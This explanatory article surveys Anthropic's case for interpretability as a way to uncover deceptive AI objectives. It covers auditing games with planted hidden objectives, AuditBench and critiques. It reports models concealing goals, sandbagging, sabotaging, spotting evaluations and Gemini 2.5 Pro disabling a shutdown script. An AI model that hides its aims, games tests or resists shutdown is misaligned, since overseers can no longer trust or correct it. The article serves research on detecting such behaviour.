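# Anthropic's argument that interpretability is needed to know what AI systems want

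## Why Anthropic says behavior cannot show what an AI system wants

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, has worked on it since its founding in 2021. Its leaders argue that developers need some way to look inside a powerful AI system before they can trust it. Nobody can reliably learn a system's goals from its behavior alone, they say, because a system that deceived people would behave well whenever people tested it. Two of Anthropic's founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, have made this case most fully in public. Olah was among the first to attempt such research systematically. Their arguments overlap, but they differ on what would count as success.

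### Trained, not programmed

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei contrasts language models with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Nobody programs a language model's behavior this way. Developers choose an architecture, which determines how the model's internal numbers combine, and a training target, such as predicting the next word of a text or earning good ratings from people. An automatic procedure then gradually adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs score well on the target.

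Ordinary software goes from a design document to source code to a compiled program. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a February 2023 talk, Olah said that with a neural network "there was never anything like source code in the middle." He often says that developers grow these systems. In his remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas" (2026), he contrasted them with airplanes, which engineers understand because they designed every part.

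Nobody writes down a model's objective, meaning the aim that would explain and predict its behavior across many situations, including new ones. Asking what a system "wants" means asking what its objective is, and leaves open whether the system feels anything. Knowing the training target is not enough to identify the objective, because models with quite different objectives could all score well on the same target.

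Researchers can investigate what an AI system wants in two ways. A behavioral, or black-box, method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box method reads or changes the numbers inside the model, mostly its activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes while it processes text. Activations change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Olah compared the weights to a program and the activations to its memory.

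A model's activations are a list of numbers that is hard to interpret directly. Researchers first looked at single neurons, each of which supplies one number. Some neurons in image models responded specifically to cars or wheels, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons. The patterns overlap but interfere little, because few of the concepts come up at once. A pattern that corresponds to a concept people can recognize is called a feature. To find features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of patterns from a very long catalog. A penalty during its training limits each sum to a small fraction of the catalog,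 and people can often interpret the patterns that remain in use.

Anthropic used this tool to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also amplify a feature and watch the result. When Anthropic's team amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Olah described another feature on the Lex Fridman Podcast that makes Claude lie when researchers force it on.

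Researchers have recently questioned the theory behind the tool. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most single neurons are readable. He calls this a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Most current tools still do not work neuron by neuron.

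### Amodei's argument from deception

Amodei makes the argument in a few sentences of his main text and one footnote. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Training could give a model, without anyone intending it, the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power.
2. A model that deceives people would behave well when they test it.
3. Good behavior under test is therefore unreliable evidence that a model is not deceptive.
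4. To find out, people have to look inside.

Amodei offers the first step of the argument as a possibility. In April 2025, he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real-world conditions. Experiments, many of them Anthropic's own, had shown models deceiving people after somewhat artificial training, and some real behavior looked vaguely like cheating on a test. Beyond that he saw "vague theoretical arguments," and he sympathized both with the people they convinced and with the people who laughed at them. Since then, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, has mentioned cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Amodei attributed the lack of evidence partly to opacity, since nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. That may be right, but it would be equally true if models had no such thoughts.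 Opacity is therefore a reason not to take much comfort from the missing evidence, but it doesn't show that deception is likely.

Amodei only implies the second step. In the footnote, he says that because testers are looking for deceit, "external behavior is not reliable," and he compares testing a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He grants that asking is "not necessarily useless," but it is about the weakest kind of behavioral evidence. Investigators also watch what suspects do when they think they are alone, and testers can try something similar with a model. Whether the comparison also applies to those tests depends on how well the model can tell them from real use.

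Anthropic had already considered harder tests in "Core Views," its 2023 statement of its approach to safety. It imagined its training methods succeeding and producing models that look well-behaved even under "honeypot" tests, which tempt a system to misbehave. Such results could mean that safe AI has turned out to be easy, or that the model is "playing along," which would be among the worst situations. Telling the two apart, the company wrote, "seems nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability." It called its investment in interpretability a "big, risky bet" and promised to change direction if other work looked more promising.

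### How much a passed test is worth

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on its second step. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, and suppose an honest model always passes the developer's tests. By Bayes' rule, the odds of deception after a test result are the odds before it, here 1 to 9, multiplied by the chance that a deceptive model would give that result and divided by the chance that an honest model would.

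| Result | Chance if the model is deceptive | Chance if it is honest | Probability of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of passes, when deceivers always pass | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Ten passes, when a deceiver passes each test 80% of the time, independently | 10.7% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Ten passes, when half of deceivers always pass and the rest pass each test 80% of the time | 55.4% | 100% | 5.8% |
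| A clean scan of the internals that catches half of deceivers and wrongly flags 5% of honest models | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |
| A clean scan that catches 90% of deceivers and wrongly flags 5% of honest models | 10% | 95% | 1.2% |

The first row shows the situation that "Core Views" describes. If deceivers always pass, the ratio is 1 and no number of passes changes the developer's estimate. But if a deceiver has a one-in-five chance of failing each test, ten passes cut the probability that the model is deceptive from 10% to about 1.2%, without anyone examining its internals. The third step of the argument therefore requires that a deceptive model could hide well enough to pass test after test, not merely that deception is possible.

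It also matters whether the tests are independent. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested, stated or not, evaluation awareness. In the third row, half of deceivers always recognize a test, so repeating tests soon stops helping. After a thousand passes, there would still be a 5.3% chance that the model is a deceiver. A developer in that position needs a different kind of evidence more than another test of the same kind.

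A scan of the internals could supply it, but scans make errors too. If a scan catches only half of deceivers, a clean result still leaves a 5.5% chance of deception, compared with 1.2% after ten passes on the imperfect tests. When it flags a model, the chance of deception is about 53%, so nearly half the models it flags would be honest. To match the ten tests, a scan would have to catch about nine in ten deceivers. Even the weak scan is useful, however. If deceivers always pass the tests, testing leaves the estimate at 10%, while a clean scan lowers it to 5.5%. If the tests are informative, a clean scan after ten passes would roughly halve the remaining 1.2%, provided its errors were independent of the tests' errors.

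### The scan Amodei proposes

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers would use it as doctors use a scan, to diagnose a problem, treat it and then check on the treatment. He expected such checks to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before release. As an early sign of practical value, he mentioned an exercise in which colleagues deliberately introduced a problem into a model and several teams identified it, some using interpretability tools.

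In another footnote, Amodei explains why an interpretability scan should be harder to fool than a behavioral test. He wants interpretability to serve as a test set for a model's aims. In machine learning, a test set is a group of examples held back from training, which researchers use because a good score on the training examples may show only that the model has fitted them. Ordinary training rewards a model for appearing to have the right aims, which makes its behavior less reliable as evidence of them. The scan can avoid this problem as long as developers don't train the model on scan results. Repeatedly adjusting the training after looking at the scan would also leak some information, though more slowly, so Amodei advises against doing it too often in one production run. The scan's reliability therefore depends partly on how developers use it. If a developer kept training until the scan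 came back clean, the model's objective could remain unchanged.

In April 2025 Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach the MRI standard within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

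Anthropic's own goal had an earlier date than the bet. By 2027, it wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems," which is a lower standard than the MRI. A scan that detected slightly more than half of deceptive models might satisfy that wording, but on the figures above, a clean result from it would leave plenty of doubt. In December 2026, weeks before the deadline, Lindsey reported that the interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand models fully toward work likely to help safety within 18 months.

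Amodei ended the essay by asking other AI companies, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability, and by urging academics to join in. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He opposed mandating interpretability scans for now, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, arguing that a one- or two-year American lead would give democracies time to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

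Even so, he doubted that companies would slow down, because so much money was at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible," and that interpretability was the most likely source of such a "smoking gun." The scan's results would then also be used to persuade other people, and for that purpose a high rate of false alarms would do at least as much harm as failing to detect deceptive systems.

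By January 2026, Anthropic had put part of the proposal into practice. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to use interpretability in "audits" of new models before releasing them. The auditors look for signs of deception, scheming and power-seeking, and check whether a model tends to behave differently when it is being evaluated. He explained "looking inside" as analyzing the "soup of numbers and operations" that makes up Claude's network. He compared this to how neuroscientists relate activity in animal brains to stimuli and behavior, then intervene to see what changes.

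### Olah's case: the situations nobody tests

Olah also worries about deception, but much of his argument doesn't depend on it. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that testing covers only the cases somebody thought to test. More capable systems sometimes change their behavior abruptly, and he most wants to catch the "unknown unknowns," problems for which nobody has written a test.

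He also fears that a model may give correct outputs while the underlying algorithm is "just trying to get reward from you" and has no aim of helping. Whenever helping people and earning reward call for the same action, such a model behaves exactly as a helpful model would. If every test is a case like this, the ratio in the calculation above is again 1. The difference would appear in some later situation where helping and earning reward call for different actions. A better lie detector would not obviously help, because the model may not have lied or hidden anything.

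Olah therefore asks for more than Amodei does. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie." Machine learning normally measures average performance over some range of examples, and researchers can learn little from an average about the worst case or about situations outside that range. He suggests finding a complete set of a model's features, which researchers could go through one by one, and then establishing that none of them contributes to the model deliberately doing what it must never do. He calls the idea "vague" and "highly speculative," and says there is a significant chance it won't work.

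A complete catalog of features is difficult to obtain. In the 2023 talk, Olah worried about a feature that becomes active only very rarely and makes the model behave quite differently when it does. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find many more features, but in 2024 Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they were probably still seeing a very small fraction of the total. He compared the rest to dark matter, some of which may always take too much computation to find. A partial catalog can still support a scan of the kind Amodei describes, which only has to find problems with high probability, but it cannot support a claim that a model will never behave in a certain way.

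Olah also acknowledges that interpretability can easily mislead. In the 2023 essay, he describes a researcher looking for a dog-head detector in an image model. A simple statistical test will seem to find one even in a layer where the model has so far detected only snouts, fur and eyes, because together those predict a dog's head very well. Someone searching a language model for deception could similarly mistake something that tends to accompany deception for deception itself. He therefore prefers to work upward from small mechanisms that researchers can check rigorously, even though this is slow. Having other AI systems do the work would speed it up, but people would then have to trust those systems too.

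In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that he had no very confident view of what the safety problem is, and he set out a series of fallbacks. Ideally, researchers would understand a powerful system completely. If they couldn't, they might understand one part of it well enough to tell whether it is manipulating someone right now. If that also failed, they might catch problems only "with some probability," which would at least sometimes give them a "mulligan," or second try, in which they scrap the model and train another.

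The idea of a mulligan goes back at least to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019). Hubinger wrote that it could help quite a lot, as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Amodei starts from the case of a model that deceives its testers, and such a model might well try to deceive the tools too.

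## The 2025 experiment: finding an objective planted in a model

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks and colleagues tested whether people can discover a model's objective when the model does not reveal it. One team planted an objective in a model, and four other teams, who did not know what it was, tried to find it. An ordinary alignment audit looks for objectives or tendencies that a model's developers did not intend, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. In this auditing game, the organizers knew the planted objective and could tell whether the teams had found it. Amodei mentioned this exercise in his essay.

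### The planted objective

Companies train chat models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training as a stand-in for human approval. Reward models make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit those mistakes. Anthropic's team trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not that helps the user. This objective is close to the one Olah worried about in 2021, when he imagined a model that gives good answers only to earn reward.

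*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team planted the objective. The team first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper listing 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these errors. The model put chocolate into recipes where it made no sense, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. The team also trained it not to admit why it did these things.

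That left five errors that the model had read about but never practiced exploiting. If training had only taught it 47 separate habits, it would have no particular reason to exploit the other five. If it does exploit them, the simplest explanation is that it has combined what it read about reward models with a general aim of pleasing them. We could then use that single objective to predict its behavior in situations that its training did not cover.

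Another possibility is that reading about an error is enough to teach the habit. A replication from December helps to separate the two explanations. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, on the same invented documents. They then tried two ways of teaching it to exploit the errors, again holding five back. When they trained it on pairs of answers, one exploiting more errors than the other, it exploited the held-back errors more than it had after reading alone. When they trained it only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practiced errors more and the held-back errors less. So a model can acquire the habits without the general aim. The researchers suspect that imperfect filtering explains the second result, because some examples may have shown the model passing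 up a chance to exploit a held-back error.

The researchers also ran a stricter test, using preferences that were new to the model. They put several news articles into the prompt, one of which reported that reward models favor a feature such as bullet points. They then asked the model about an unrelated article and checked whether it used bullet points more often than when the news article attributed the same preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, this gap grew by 11 percentage points in Anthropic's Haiku model. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence that training produced a single objective is therefore stronger for Haiku, the original model, than for the Llama copy.

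### How the four teams fared

Three of the four teams identified the objective, according to *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University. This fits Amodei's statement that "multiple" teams succeeded. The team that failed had only API access, so it could send the model messages and read the replies but could not examine its training data or internals.

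An auditor with full access can do three quite different things: question the model, search the text it trained on, or read its activations.

Questioning a model quickly reveals odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the reasons for them are much harder to learn this way. The Llama replication shows that a model's own explanation may be unreliable. Before its training in concealment, the model said when asked that reward models favor answers like the ones it was giving. Afterwards it said that it simply found its odd way of stating probabilities helpful, though it still exploited the errors at the same rate.

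Some kinds of questioning worked better on the original model. UNU reports that the model was more likely to reveal its objective when it wrote the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, 1.2% of such samples in the original experiment revealed something about reward-model errors, as did 11.4% of samples in which the model continued a text about the assistant in the third person. Neither method requires access to the model's internals or training data, but the auditor needs enough control over the input to make the model continue something other than its own reply.

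Searching the training data could reveal the planted objective immediately, because the invented documents describe the reward-model errors in plain English. The auditors could use semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, but they still needed to know what to search for. An auditor who had seen only the chocolate and the strange code might not think of reward models.

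The auditors used sparse autoencoders to read the model's internals. An auditor can get the model to show one of its habits, note which features are active, and then find training passages that activate the same features. UNU calls this technique a key factor in the teams' success. It led auditors to the invented documents in some cases where semantic search had failed, though in others semantic search did about as well.

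UNU doesn't say which of these methods each winning team used. The losing team lacked both the internals and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. It may not even show that access mattered. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail because of skill or luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The winners' record is also less impressive than it sounds, since auditors who succeed only half the time would win three games out of three one time in eight.

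The experiment shows that auditors can sometimes find an objective that a model has been trained to hide, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they would succeed.

### Replacing the human auditors

Anthropic explained in July 2025 why it is hard to run the experiment with more human teams. People who have learned the answer can't take part again, auditors differ in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is "near-impossible." AI auditors can start from the same point as many times as researchers like, so researchers can give a tool to some of them, withhold it from others and compare the success rates.

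Anthropic built an AI investigator that could talk to the model, analyze its training data and use interpretability tools. In one published example, it used a model's internals to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. To win the 2025 game, it had to find the objective behind such habits.

Working alone under realistic conditions, the investigator succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Pooling is difficult partly because a correct answer can be hard to recognize. At 13% each, five independent investigations would include at least one success about half the time, but with a real model nobody would know which report to believe.

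Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both "key to winning" the game. This is better evidence than the four human teams could provide, because it rests on many attempts, but Anthropic acknowledged that it has weaknesses. The researchers had used the same game while developing the investigator, so its score may overstate its ability. AI auditors also lose track of long investigations in ways that people don't, and a tool that helps them might not help a person as much.

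Two other agents in the project relied on behavior. One held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had planted in test models, but it produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. The other wrote tests for behaviors that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its test correctly distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. Both had an easier task than the investigator because they had to detect a behavior but not explain its cause.

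### Reading the objective or finding the documents

Anthropic qualified its earlier successes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced a newer tool. It explained that interpretability tools had helped auditors win the game by leading them from the model's odd habits back to the training data that had caused them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that earlier success at the task "crucially relied on training data access."

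An auditor who follows a feature to one of the invented documents learns about reward-model errors by reading English prose that Anthropic's team wrote. The activations help the auditor find that document, and a company auditing its own model has the training data to search. But this falls short of Amodei's scan, which is supposed to reveal a model's aims even if nobody ever wrote them down.

The training data also affected the July 2025 experiments through the sparse autoencoder, which is itself trained on text and learns features that reflect that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the AI investigators could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The second autoencoder did not learn clear features for reward models, so the investigators had no single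 feature that connected the chocolate with the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that sparse autoencoders work here as a complicated form of "semantic search" for incriminating text.

If so, ordinary search might work as well with less effort. In a 2026 rerun of the game, AI auditors that could search only the model's pretraining text often queried "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. But UNU describes cases in which autoencoders succeeded where semantic search had failed, and in July 2025 the AI investigators benefited from both. Sparse autoencoders seem to have helped auditors search the data, but the game gives little reason to think they would have revealed the objective without access to that data.

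How much this matters depends on where real objectives come from. Anthropic notes that in practice the data responsible for a problem might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible. If a model came to pursue reward because training kept rewarding it, as Olah feared, there might be no document about reward models for investigators to find by following a feature. Planting an objective through documents makes the game practical to run, but it leaves evidence in the training data that an objective acquired in ordinary training might not leave.

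### Llama and other planted behaviors

The December 2025 replication bears on this problem because its autoencoder was not trained on the invented documents. The researchers first tried behavioral methods on the finished Llama model. An automated questioner got almost no confessions in 100 conversations, and telling it the secret made little difference. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation or continue a third-person text also essentially failed.

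The researchers drew 100 samples with each of these last two methods. If the true rate for the user's side had been 1.2%, as in the original, they would still have found nothing about 30% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of a difference between the models. The third-person result is much stronger evidence, because at the original's rate of 11.4%, they would practically never have found nothing in 100 samples. The Llama model was harder to catch this way, which shows that a behavioral method that works on one model may not work on a close copy.

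The researchers then looked inside the model, examining the 20 features that were most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of them, number 30277, was active when the model added a country's population in parentheses, used needless decimals, recommended a film or urged people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these different behaviors, and that autoencoders might be useful in audits even if they haven't been trained on the planted material.

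But the researchers who ran the replication already knew the planted objective when they looked for the feature. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. An auditor who found it might reasonably have labeled it "technical content" and moved on to the next feature. The finding is also a correlation. To learn whether the feature drives the behavior, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the chocolate and the decimals went away. The replication did not include an auditing game, and the researchers say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

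Llama carried the same planted objective as Haiku, so the replication can't show how auditors would do with a different one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) tested a different one in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, applying Anthropic's usual audit to models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The 2025 game had no such check for false alarms, because its teams were asked to find out what was wrong with a single model. Two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, however, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

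Anyone who talked to the model in the 2025 game could see its habits, although it hid the reasons for them. The game therefore didn't test the central problem in Amodei's argument, which is a model that behaves well whenever people test it. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, comes closer to that problem because each wrong answer could be an honest mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which the research organization FAR.AI lists among its publications, found that neither black-box methods nor simple methods using the model's internals could consistently distinguish sandbagging from ordinary weakness. Further training to draw out the model's abilities did reliably restore its full performance.

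## The case for behavioral testing and against relying on interpretability

Critics of the case for interpretability make three claims of very different strength. Some say that taking a model apart to see how it works is close to hopeless. Others think it is useful but doubt that it can ever assure anyone that a model is safe. Researchers who have compared tools directly have found that behavioral methods currently uncover more. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Even if behavioral methods find more in 2026, interpretability may later overtake them, and it may be worth using even if it can't assure anyone that a model is safe.

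### Is reverse-engineering hopeless?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers a few weeks after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) come closest to calling mechanistic interpretability hopeless. This approach tries to explain a model's behavior by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for it.

Critics of relying on interpretability point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. In systems like these, huge numbers of parts influence one another weakly, and the patterns that matter appear only at a higher level. The critics also note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, engineers could presumably have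 built a far smaller model. Any summary short enough to read will therefore leave out rare cases, where the danger often lies.

The size argument works well against a complete account of a model, such as the one Olah hopes for, but less well against Amodei's scan. A doctor can find a tumor without describing the rest of the body. Likewise, a scan for deception is needed to settle only one question, and the answer could be short even if the model is enormous. The scan might still miss a tendency that appears only in rare cases, as Olah fears.

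Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record and call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent." Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset but responded to different kinds in another. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

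That was too harsh even in May 2025, since some auditors had already used sparse autoencoders to find the documents behind a planted objective. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend a white-box method, representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons at once and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. So they disagree with Anthropic mostly about how to look inside models. They suggest that Amodei's MRI comparison supports their approach, because an MRI shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

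### Useful, but no assurance

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. His personal essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he no longer does. He accepts that a capable deceptive model could say whatever its testers want to hear. But he thinks it is an "isolated demand for rigor" to conclude that we must therefore rely on the model's internals, because this holds behavioral tests to a very high standard without asking whether interpretability could meet it.

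Nanda doubts that interpretability could show that a model isn't misaligned. Autoencoders reproduce a model's activations imperfectly, and whatever they leave out could matter. Researchers can't easily tell whether they have understood what goes on inside a model, because they have no known correct answer to check against. Models seem to contain some clean structure and many messy, half-learned rules of thumb. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, because when a tool finds nothing, the researchers may have missed something.

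One reader replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another reader answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small components they cover.

Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Such a standard is demanding. The developer in the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. If the scan again wrongly flags 5% of honest models, it would have to catch about 99.1% of deceptive ones for a single clean result to lower that chance to 0.1%.

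Nanda expects that, without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioral testing will be this reliable for superintelligent systems, though he isn't very confident and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He would combine imperfect safeguards instead. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, takes little compute to run and could give the first warning. Another model could then read the chain of thought, the reasoning that the first model writes out before it answers. Developers could also edit that reasoning so that the model thinks it has already concluded that it isn't in a test, or question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies. Even an unreliable interpretability tool helps, as long as it doesn't fail in the same cases as all the other safeguards.

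Nanda later added a correction saying that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. The narrower dispute that remains is whether a scan could ever be good enough for developers to rely on a clean result.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and at first it judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept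 they wanted to detect or change. If that holds generally, a simpler tool such as a probe may be better for detecting deception, which researchers can name in advance, and autoencoders may help more with finding an objective that nobody has imagined.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's account of its new approach, takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about real use, then subtracted the difference while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The subtraction might have made the model behave worse for some other reason, but the DeepMind team doubts it. Nanda called the method "incredibly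 stupid" but admired the result, which required very little understanding of the model. The example also supports Amodei's argument, because the behavioral tests had failed for the reason he gives and a white-box method partly repaired them.

In another case, behavioral methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of math problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team read its chain of thought and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team once assumed that work on a model's internals was inherently more rigorous, but says it no longer believes this.

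The team answers "Maybe?" to the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" It has given up on doing complete reverse-engineering itself but still wants some researchers to pursue it. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team concedes that undirected research may find things its own approach would miss, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities in a similar way.

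### AuditBench: which tools find more

DeepMind's case for behavioral methods rested on a few examples. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models. The researchers chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and planted each one in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Two copies learned the behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaved that way. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using a milder method for one copy in each pair and a more effective one for the other.

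Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was the investigator. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and it usually had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous because Haiku didn't have to identify which guess was right. The researchers tried each set of tools in nearly 900 investigations, with 16 runs per model.

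| What the investigator had | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat only | Behavioral | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | Behavioral | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side, with the same help | Behavioral | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | Behavioral | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the second model | Behavioral | 34.5–35.0% |
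| Summaries of conversations held by an automated tester | Behavioral | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools did help on one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The five white-box tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Success stayed at about 34% on models taught by demonstration with the same milder training. White-box tools made the investigator perform slightly worse on models with the more effective training against confessing.

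Behavioral tools therefore found more, but much of their lead also came from the documents. The best tool has a model continue raw text, the form in which the document-trained models learned about their behavior. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. Its overall rate was 58.0% across four groups of equal size, which implies only about 31% on the models taught by demonstration. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the more effective training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Interpretability tools in the 2025 game may have mainly helped auditors recover planted documents, and a similar doubt applies to the best behavioral tool here.

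The set-up also gave the winning tools an advantage, because a second model wrote varied prompts for them and could take hints from the investigator. The autoencoder analyzed the same 50 generic prompts every time, and if a planted behavior is unrelated to those prompts, the activations may contain no trace of it.

Even a tool that surfaces good evidence may not help if the investigator doesn't use it or draws the wrong conclusion. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation without a second model, Haiku never tried it. When a tool steered models toward honesty, they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and Haiku wasted time following up. On the models that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.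 It made similar mistakes with behavioral evidence, such as when it read summaries describing a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic and concluded that the model was a sycophant.

Checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easier than thinking of the right one. The scores therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tool, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the autoencoder. On one model that opposed AI regulation, adding the autoencoder raised Haiku's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Two of the behavioral tools raised them to 15.

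The way researchers plant a behavior can also distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined two other collections of test models and found that the training had often damaged the models' ability to chat or reason normally. In a collection of 19 models, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words revealed the planted quirk more readily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). White-box tools may therefore do worse on damaged test models than they would on a commercial one. But training on documents can leave unusually obvious traces in a model's activations, which would make the same tools look better than they are.

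### Saboteurs that do not hide

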